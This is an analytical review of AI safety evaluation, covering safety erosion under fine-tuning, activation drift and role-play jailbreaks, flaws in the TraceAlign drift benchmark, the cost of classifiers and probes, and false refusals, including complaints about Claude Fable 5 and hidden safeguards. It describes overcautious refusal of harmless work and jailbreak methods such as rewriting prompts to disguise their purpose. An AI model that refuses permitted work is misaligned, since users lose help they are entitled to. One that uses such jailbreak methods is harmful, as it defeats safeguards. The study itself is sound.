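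A rise in failures also can't be expressed as a percentage of the starting rate when that rate is zero. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the safety-trained models had an attack success rate of 0% before further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one of them on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples raised the rate to 83%. When the examples were chosen to conflict less with its safety training, the rate rose only to 54%. That is a 35% reduction, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

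*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead reports the share of safety behaviour that a model keeps. Models kept 62% to 72% of it after training on the examples that called for the largest updates to their weights, and 83% to 88% after training on examples that called for moderate updates.

### Movement inside the model

Some researchers measure drift in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and in their normal assistant character. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal answers to get a direction. A response whose activations lie less far along this direction has drifted further from the model's normal assistant character.

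To test whether this movement predicts harm, researchers gave each model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the model's position in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

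Lu and colleagues also tried preventing the movement. If v is the direction, with length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position along it, the software changes the activations h to

$$h'=h-v\,\min\big(0,\;\langle h,v\rangle-\tau\big)$$

This leaves h unchanged when its position is above τ and otherwise raises it to τ. The change cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four general tests. Those jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut from limiting this kind of drift still leaves a success rate of at least a quarter.

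The size of an internal change can be an even poorer guide to safety when researchers measure it in the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Training may also be intended to change a model's internals. *GRAFT*, a method for auditing preference training, measures "angular drift" between a model's activations before and after training, and a large value may only mean that the training had an effect.

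### Change over a long conversation

Lu and colleagues also tracked their measure over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous response. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, and a change of subject can look like gradual drift.

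Researchers disagree about whether drift keeps growing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift in Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation. Dongre and colleagues found that the divergence from GPT-4.1 levelled off. To explain this, they fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

and found that b was negative for every model. They interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has strayed. But b would also be about −1 if the divergence simply varied at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one. Five of their six estimates lie between −0.9 and −1.5. The results support a plateau over the eight turns they tested, but they are weak evidence of a force that maintains it. Reminders also raised the estimated plateau for Llama 3.1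 70B slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, although they lowered it for the other two models.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score for long tasks in which each step looks correct but the steps together depart from what the user wanted. Like context drift, intent drift can happen without any unsafe text.

### How the Alignment Drift Benchmark was built

TraceAlign's results come from the Alignment Drift Benchmark (ADB), a set of 5,200 adversarial prompts. Cybercrime has 1,200 prompts. Weapons and explosives, self-harm and medical misinformation, hate and harassment, and financial crime have 1,000 each. Das, Jain and Chadha built the set in four steps:

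1. They collected 2,500 prompts from public datasets used for safety training and moderation.
2. GPT-4 wrote two or three versions of each, keeping the subject but disguising the purpose. They report more than 8,000 candidates, although three versions of every prompt would give only 7,500.
3. G-Eval, a scoring method that also uses GPT-4, removed candidates that seemed unlikely to lead to harmful responses.
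4. Llama-2-Chat-13B, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and a safety-trained version of GPT-NeoX-20B answered the remaining prompts. A prompt stayed in the set only if all three models gave a "misaligned, unsafe, or non-refusing response" containing text that the researchers could trace to known unsafe sources.

They then tested the defences on the same three models. The table gives the OLMo-2 results, with the reductions calculated from the drift rates.

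| Defence | Drift rate | Fall in percentage points | Drift reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | – | – |
| Filter (TraceShield) | 14.6% | 27.2 | 65% |
| Training penalty (CBD loss) | 16.1% | 25.7 | 61% |
| Decoding veto (Prov-Decode) | 12.4% | 29.4 | 70% |
| Filter and penalty | 9.3% | 32.5 | 78% |
| Penalty and veto | 8.8% | 33.0 | 79% |
| Filter and veto | 7.7% | 34.1 | 82% |
| All three | 6.2% | 35.6 | 85% |

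The headline figure of 85% matches the last row of the table. The paper also reports that the filter reduces drift by up to 80%, but on OLMo-2 that would require a drift rate of 8.4%, well below the 14.6% in the table. Elsewhere it reports that the filter lowers drift from 42.1% to 14.6%, but 42.1% is the average undefended rate of the three models, while 14.6% matches the result for OLMo-2 alone.

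The number of unsafe responses that a given percentage reduction in drift prevents depends on the starting rate. A fall from 2% to 0.3% is also an 85% reduction, but it prevents 1.7 unsafe responses per 100 prompts instead of 35.6. Adding the penalty to the filter and veto prevents 1.5 more per 100 than the filter and veto alone. A developer could describe that as a 19% reduction in the remaining drift or as an increase in the total reduction from 82% to 85%.

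Das, Jain and Chadha describe the combined result as synergistic, but judging by the table, the defences seem to overlap. The filter alone leaves 35% of the original unsafe responses, the penalty 39% and the veto 30%. If each defence worked as well on the responses the others missed as it does alone, all three together would leave about 4%, a drift rate of 1.7%. The actual rate is 6.2%, more than three times as high. Some overlap is expected because all three look for the same matches with unsafe training text.

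### Why the undefended rate is surprisingly low

Every prompt in the benchmark had previously made all three models fail, but in the undefended test OLMo-2 failed on only 41.8% of them, Llama 2 on 43.5% and GPT-NeoX on 40.9%. Because models sample their responses, some prompts that made a model fail once won't do so again, but this can't explain such a large drop.

Let q be the chance that a prompt makes all three models fail in one round, and p the chance that it makes a particular model fail. The researchers kept 5,200 of about 8,000 candidates, so q must have averaged about 65% or more. One model fails at least as often as all three fail together, so p is never less than q. Selection also favours prompts with a high q. In a second round under the same conditions, a model's expected failure rate on the selected prompts is therefore

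$$\frac{\mathbb E[q\,p]}{\mathbb E[q]}\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb E[q^2]}{\mathbb E[q]}\;\ge\;\mathbb E[q]\approx 0.65$$

Something other than chance must have changed between selection and testing, perhaps the decoding settings or the prompt format. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that slight changes to prompts can significantly alter attack success rates.

The definition of failure may also have changed between selection and the final test. The selection rule accepted any "non-refusing" response, even a harmless one, while the drift rate is supposed to count only unsafe responses. Some of the printed prompts ask for the kind of historical or journalistic information an ordinary library would hold, so answering them wouldn't necessarily be unsafe. The paper doesn't explain the gap or name the judge that decided which responses were unsafe in the final test.

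### Prompts chosen for traceable answers

A more serious problem is that the researchers kept a prompt only if they could trace text in the models' responses to unsafe sources. The defences rely on the same kind of evidence, so the test set favours unsafe responses that the defences can detect and leaves out prompts whose unsafe responses use original wording.

Suppose the library chatbot gives away endings in 1,000 replies. It copies a passage from the novel in 300 of them and uses its own words in the other 700. A filter that catches every copied passage would cut spoilers by 30%. If a researcher tested the filter only on the prompts that had produced copied passages, and the chatbot gave the same replies, the filter would appear to cut spoilers by 100%.

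Models don't repeat their replies exactly, so the advantage in the real test was smaller. About a third of OLMo-2's unsafe responses got past the exact-matching filter even on prompts chosen in this way, and the filter would probably miss a larger share on prompts chosen without regard to tracing.

The researchers also used the benchmark to set up the defences, choosing the BCI threshold of 20 based on its adversarial responses. This is a minor concern, because a single number fitted to thousands of responses is unlikely to work much better on them than on similar new ones.

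The training data for the penalty is a bigger concern. Das, Jain and Chadha built preference pairs from the benchmark, trained on 80,000 pairs and tested the result on "a fixed ADB subset". They don't say whether this subset excluded the training prompts. If it didn't, the model may have learned how to answer those prompts in particular, which could affect every row of the table that includes the penalty. The filter and veto involve no training, so their combined rate of 7.7% doesn't have this problem.

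The penalty also lacks a suitable comparison, which would be a second copy of the model trained on the same pairs with ordinary DPO. The DPO model listed in the paper has a drift rate of 41.8%, exactly the rate for the released version of OLMo-2, so it was probably the released model. If so, the fall to 16.1% combines the effect of the new pairs with any effect of the penalty.

### Two definitions of attack success

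Alongside the drift rate, the paper reports an attack success rate, which it defines in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of prompts that get past a model's safety measures. In an appendix, it is the share of responses that ordinary classifiers marked as safe but that the researchers later attributed to unsafe training text.

These definitions can give opposite results. Unlike the first, the second would exclude dangerous instructions that match no training document, but could count a harmless sentence copied from an unsafe document as a success. The second definition also favours TraceShield, which removes responses with high-scoring matches, so the rate should fall even if those responses were harmless.

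Which definition the researchers used is unclear from the numbers. With the filter, the rate fell from 75.2% to 26.1% for OLMo-2, and by similar amounts for the other two models. The falls are 46 to 49 percentage points, or 63% to 65% of the starting rates, but the text describes them as 50–60%, which fits neither calculation. Another table gives an undefended attack success rate of 65.2% for the DPO model, although its drift rate is the same as OLMo-2's. That table also lists a refusal rate of 74.9%. Refusals and unsafe responses would add up to more than 100%, so either the two rates come from different prompts or many responses count as both.

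### Measuring drift more reliably

The 85% figure shows that the defences can greatly reduce unsafe responses to prompts that have previously led these models to produce traceable text. It is not a good estimate of how much they would reduce unsafe output in general.

A better test would use prompts that were not used to choose the threshold or train the model. Another team could write them, and the test should keep prompts even if their unsafe responses have no match in the training data. Researchers could report results separately for responses with and without a match to show how far tracing can address the problem. All versions of one original prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, since training on one version may improve the model's responses to the others.

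The judge should label responses without using the BCI or any match with the unsafe index. Otherwise, like the defences, it could miss paraphrases and count an unsafe response as safe just because its wording is new.

The test also needs harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would achieve a 100% drift reduction. Das, Jain and Chadha report that the three defences together refused 2.7% of safe prompts, but the ADB contains only adversarial ones. DriftCheck includes harmless prompts, but most are general-knowledge questions that look nothing like its harmful ones. Harmless prompts on the same subjects as the adversarial ones would be a harder and more useful test.

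Researchers should also give the rates before and after the defence, the difference in percentage points, and a confidence interval. The TraceAlign paper reports a relative margin of error of 1.3% for all its figures. But for a drift rate of 41.8% on 5,200 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, or 3% of the rate. For 6.2%, it is 0.7 points, or 11% of the rate. If the two measurements are independent, the 95% interval for the drift reduction is about 83% to 87%. The size of the ADB subset is unknown, and with only 500 prompts the interval would widen to about 79% to 90%. Neither interval accounts for how the researchers chose the prompts, which could matter far more.

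A complete result might look like this example, which uses invented numbers. On 1,000 new adversarial prompts, unsafe responses, as scored by an independent judge, fell from 20% to 12%. This is a fall of 8 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 11) and a drift reduction of 40%. On 1,000 harmless prompts about the same subjects, false refusals rose from 3% to 5%.

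## What the methods cost in computing, refusals and quality

A safety method can use extra computing power once, during training, or with every response. It can also delay the first word of a response, refuse harmless requests or make answers worse. A method can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a filter that refused everything would need almost no computing power and would leave the model's abilities intact, but nobody could use them.

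Safety penalties add computation only during training. In the TraceAlign paper, Das, Jain and Chadha report that their CBD loss adds 15% to the compute for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning takes 1,000 hours of processor time and the finished service uses 100,000 hours a month, the penalty adds 150 hours once, while a filter that adds 1% to every response adds 1,000 hours every month. But a developer who retrained the model each month for a new safety policy would use 1,150 hours a month on fine-tuning, slightly more than the filter uses.

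### Computing costs and what they are compared with

Published overheads use different baselines, so the percentages in this table don't form a ranking.

| Method | Reported cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% more compute | The model without classifiers |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | Overhead of Anthropic's rebuilt version of its first system |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | The same |
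| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | The same |
| Probe and classifier | About 1% more compute | Claude Opus 4.0 without classifiers |
| TraceShield | Under 80 ms per 100-token response, or 100 ms per query | No filter |
| Prov-Decode | 15–20% more time, or 10–15% elsewhere in the paper | Ordinary beam search |
| GeDi, in the same paper's test | 110–140% more time | Ordinary beam search |
| CBD loss | 15% more fine-tuning compute | Presumably DPO without the penalty |
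| SecDecoding | Up to 1.5 times faster | Presumably writing one token at a time |

The two figures for Anthropic's final system agree. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put its overhead at 3.5% of the older system's, and Anthropic gives the older system's overhead as 23.7% of the model's own compute:

$$0.035\times 23.7\%\approx 0.8\%$$

That rounds to the 1% that Anthropic reports. The match is approximate, because the 3.5% refers to a rebuilt version of the first system. The 1% also depends on the size of the model being guarded, because the same classifier would increase a smaller model's compute by a larger percentage.

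Most of the saving comes from running the expensive classifier less often. In an earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage filter as

$$\text{cost}=c_1+f\,c_2$$

where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second classifier's full cost. In the final system, the first stage is almost free and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. The ratio is about 8, which is the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

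They also describe a hundredfold reduction in computing, but that figure comes from a test on recorded exchanges about dangerous weapons. In real traffic, sending 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier takes about one-eighteenth as much computing as sending all of them.

### Why a probe is almost free

Because the guarded model has already computed the activations, a probe needs only two operations for each one, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. For each token, the probe needs

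$$2\times 46\times 4096=376{,}832$$

operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The probe therefore does about 21,000 times less work than the classifier. The guarded model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe detected harmful prompts better than a separate classifier using 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but less well than one using 9%. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier worked slightly better than a separate classifier using 25%. They put the compute needed at 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. Nobody had tested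 these detectors against attacks aimed directly at them.

### The price of steering and searching

Prov-Decode's overhead looks small partly because the baseline, beam search, already takes a lot of computation. Das, Jain and Chadha measured the overhead on Llama-2-Chat-13B with a beam width of 5, so the model was extending five partial responses at once. Most chat services sample a single response. A service that switched from sampling to Prov-Decode would also have to run the beam search, which takes roughly five times as many operations per token.

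In that test, Prov-Decode took 17.8% longer than beam search, and GeDi took more than twice as long. GeDi's longer runtime is plausible because it runs a second language model at every step, while Prov-Decode looks up phrases in an index. But the test also lists PALMS as a decoding method that adds 90–120% to runtime. PALMS fine-tunes a model on a small set of examples written to reflect chosen values, which shouldn't slow generation. The test may have used a different method under that name, so its runtimes need independent confirmation.

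SecDecoding runs an additional small model, but Wang and colleagues report that it can be up to 1.5 times faster. The gain comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. For example, if a pass of the large model takes 1 unit of time and each drafted token takes 0.1, drafting and checking three tokens takes 1.3 units. If the large model accepts one of them on average and supplies the next token itself, it produces two tokens in 1.3 units instead of 2, about 1.5 times as fast.

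Developers can use speculative decoding without any safety method, so the speed-up doesn't show that steering itself makes generation faster. A fair test would compare steered and unsteered versions that both use speculative decoding. Speculative decoding also saves time rather than computation, since the large model still has to process drafted tokens that it then rejects.

Value-filtered decoding needs more computation for some responses than for others. To score a candidate token, the system runs the model on the text with that token added. An accepted token adds little computation, because the model needs that run anyway to write the next token. Each rejected token requires another run, and the system may reject up to 40. Einbinder and colleagues report that their method is about as efficient as the methods they tested it against.

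Choosing among finished responses takes far more computation. Best-of-N with 20 samples requires 20 times as much generation as a single response, plus the computation for the safety and reward models to score the samples. InferenceGuard generates 128 continuations at each step, so it needs over 100 times as much generation as a single response. Parallel processors can reduce the wait, but the developer still pays for all the computation.

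### Waiting for the first word

Users notice delay more than computation. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe on the prompt doesn't have to delay the response, and neither does a small classifier, since it can run alongside the main model. Probes that add a question about harm to the end of the prompt can cause a delay because the main model has to process the extra text. A two-stage filter delays only the few prompts that go to the second stage.

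When the filter checks the response, a probe can score it while the model is generating it. A separate classifier can process each token only after the model has produced it, so its score arrives at least one step late.

TraceShield's 80-millisecond figure excludes the largest delay, which is the wait for the model to finish its response before the check can start. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token response takes 2 seconds to write and 0.08 seconds to check. The check adds only 4% to the total time, but a user who would have started reading almost immediately now waits 2.08 seconds.

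### How many people a filter refuses

A refusal rate below 1% can still affect many people. The next table converts the published rates into refusals per 10 million requests.

| System | Requests tested | Refusal rate | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Production traffic | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Rebuilt version of that system | Production traffic | 0.073% | 7,300 |
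| Exchange classifier | Production traffic | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | Production traffic | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.050% | 5,000 |
| All three TraceAlign defences | Safe test prompts | 2.7% | 270,000 |

Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two rates come from different traffic. The rebuilt version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is 32%. The final system also refused more than the exchange classifier and the cascade did, so it may have used less computing in exchange for some extra refusals.

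Cunningham, Wei and colleagues provide direct evidence that refusal rates depend on the traffic used to measure them. They set the thresholds of the rebuilt system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the rebuilt system refused almost twice as many requests as the exchange classifier. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored real requests without blocking them. These production rates also include any harmful requests the filters caught, so the rate of harmless requests refused should be somewhat lower.

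Das, Jain and Chadha measured the TraceAlign refusal rates on safe prompts that they don't describe in detail. The filter alone refused 2.1% of them, the training penalty 1.7% and the decoding veto 1.9%. Together they refused 2.7%, well below the sum of 5.7%, so they must often refuse the same prompts. Ordinary users might trigger fewer refusals than these prompts did, but the combined rate would have to fall by a factor of 54 to match Anthropic's.

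When harmful requests are rare, most refusals will be mistakes even if the filter is accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest. It makes 950 correct refusals and about 5,000 false ones, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes.

False refusals also add up when software sends many requests to complete one task. If each of 200 requests has an independent 0.05% chance of a false refusal, the task has a 9.5% chance of at least one. At 2.7% per request, at least one false refusal is almost certain.

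### Tests of false refusal

Ordinary traffic contains few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so researchers write test sets of them. XSTest introduced this approach. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OR-Bench expanded it to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas's more recent test of 21 open models found almost no such relationship, so false refusals don't seem to be an unavoidable consequence of safety.

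These tests are better suited to comparing models on the same difficult prompts than to predicting how often a model will refuse ordinary requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expected far more false alarms on OR-Bench than in typical use, because so many of its prompts are borderline. SafeDPO's refusal rate on everyday requests could likewise differ from its 12.4% on XSTest.

Weidener and colleagues built a more specialised test for biology, with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated organism. In May 2026, they sent each prompt five times to 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

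A low refusal rate wasn't always a good sign. On 15 separate prompts that any careful model should refuse, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, while all four Claude models refused every time.

To measure how well a model discriminates between prompts, Weidener and colleagues subtract its refusal rate on the benign prompts from its rate on the highest-risk ones:

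$$J=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{highest risk})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{benign})$$

The score is the share of the highest-risk prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses 98% of the highest-risk prompts and 95% of the benign ones therefore scores 0.03, while one that refuses 85% and 10% scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It did not improve on the highest-risk prompts, which suggests that it refused more of the benign ones.

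This score counts refusing a highest-risk prompt as correct, but those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment. A high J therefore shows that a model responds to the level of risk, not that it makes the right decision each time. Nine of the 18 leading models often gave partial help with these prompts, which a simple count of refusals doesn't capture.

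Weidener and colleagues attribute much of the difference between companies to the systems around the models rather than to the weights. Their judges attributed 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals to "safety policy", which suggests a standard response from a filter. Rewording the general instructions to the model changed Anthropic's refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, while other companies' rates changed by 27 to 87 points. That check used only 36 prompts and five models, but it suggests that, with at least some models, developers can raise or lower false refusals considerably by changing a sentence or two of instructions.

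### What users of Fable 5 noticed

After Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, security researchers complained of such errors, and Syzov (2026) collected their complaints on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable refused requests with even an indirect link to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model, and he suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. These complaints give examples of harmless tasks that the filter disrupted, but they don't show how often this happened.

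Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is hard to compare with the rates above because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, all equally and independently likely to be flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or 26,000 per 10 million. That would be five times the rate for the system on Sonnet 4.5. However, most flagged users still got an answer from another model.

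Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends this trade. Anthropic was not going to release the model without safeguards, so users would otherwise have gotten the weaker model 100% of the time instead of 5%. This is a good reason to prefer Fable 5 to no release, but it doesn't show that the filter had to be so strict. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to bring the rate down to 1%.

Later changes suggest there was room for improvement. The August update that cut biology diversions by about 85% kept some restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic accepts that the cybersecurity classifiers will block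 some harmless uses because it wants a wide safety margin around a more capable model.

Diverting requests to a weaker model also reduces quality more for some users than for others. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted version, scores far above Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers divert cybersecurity requests to that model. A security specialist therefore loses nearly all the benefit of the newer model, while someone editing a novel may never notice the filter.

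Some losses don't appear in refusal counts. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's description of its short-lived hidden safeguards against building competing models, which used methods such as altered prompts, steering or small changes to the weights. Anthropic expected them to affect only 0.03% of developers. Ready objected that a developer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused or the company had weakened it.

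### Does safety training make models less able?

Einbinder and colleagues list a loss of general ability among the drawbacks of fine-tuning, citing work from 2024. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found clear losses of helpfulness but less evidence of reduced reasoning ability. The largest drop, from 0.87 to 0.50, appeared in human ratings of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, though part of it was intended. Other losses were narrow, such as ParaPO's reduction in the ability to recite quotations.

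How much helpfulness or general performance a model loses depends heavily on the training method. OpenAI's safe-completion training produced a more helpful model than refusal training did. Goodfire removed the preference pairs that taught harmful compliance, with no loss of general performance.

Kim and Kim varied the parts of the refusals in their safety training examples and tested the resulting models on general knowledge, school mathematics, science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The differences in performance were negligible, even though removing the stock apology greatly reduced false refusals. A developer can therefore correct one side effect of safety training without harming general ability. The study doesn't establish whether safety training itself harms general ability, because all the models compared had received some form of it.

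False refusals can also look like a loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 mathematics questions and answers 720 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 72% overall but 80% on the questions it attempted. This may explain why CAST cut a model's mathematics score to nearly zero in Kwon and colleagues' test. The model may have kept most of its ability but refused to answer. The user gets no correct answer either way, but the developer could fix a refusal by adjusting a threshold, while lost ability might require retraining.

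### Why perplexity says little about usefulness

Das, Jain and Chadha support their claim that TraceAlign preserves quality mainly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})\Big)$$

A lower number means better prediction. With all three defences, perplexity on MMLU questions rose by only 0.21.

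A small rise in perplexity can hide a large loss of accuracy, because perplexity is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a multiple-choice question and its answer take up 100 tokens, and the last token is the letter of the correct option. A model gives that letter a probability of 0.9 before a safety method is applied and 0.1 afterwards, while its predictions for the other 99 tokens stay the same. The model would now usually get the question wrong, but its perplexity would rise by a factor of only 9<sup>1/100</sup>, or 1.022. A perplexity of 8 would become 8.18, a smaller increase than the one reported for TraceAlign. TraceAlign may not have ruined the model's answers, but the perplexity figure can't rule it out. Accuracy on the same questions would have been more informative.

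Perplexity is even less useful for judging a filter. TraceShield leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model's perplexity would be the same even if the filter blocked every response. Das, Jain and Chadha also asked people to rate the quality of 200 refusals, and the full system scored 4.7 out of 5, but even a well-written refusal is little help to someone whose request was harmless.

Similarity to the base model has a different weakness. Einbinder and colleagues convert each steered response and the matching base response into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how closely the lists agree. High similarity may mean that steering failed if the base response was unsafe, because a good replacement should differ from it. When the base response was safe, low similarity can reveal needless changes, but the score doesn't measure correctness. Suppose the library chatbot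 correctly says that a novel came out in 1931. Changing the year to 1913 makes the sentence wrong but leaves it almost identical, while a correct answer in different words could score lower.

Two samples from the same model differ even without steering. A researcher could measure that difference first to find out how much of the change after steering is due to more than chance.

Einbinder and colleagues also compared helpfulness separately for safe and unsafe outputs. This is more informative than an overall average, which would penalise a method for declining harmful requests. On safe outputs, the three rival methods made responses less helpful, while value-filtered decoding caused no significant loss. On unsafe outputs, it performed about as well as the others.
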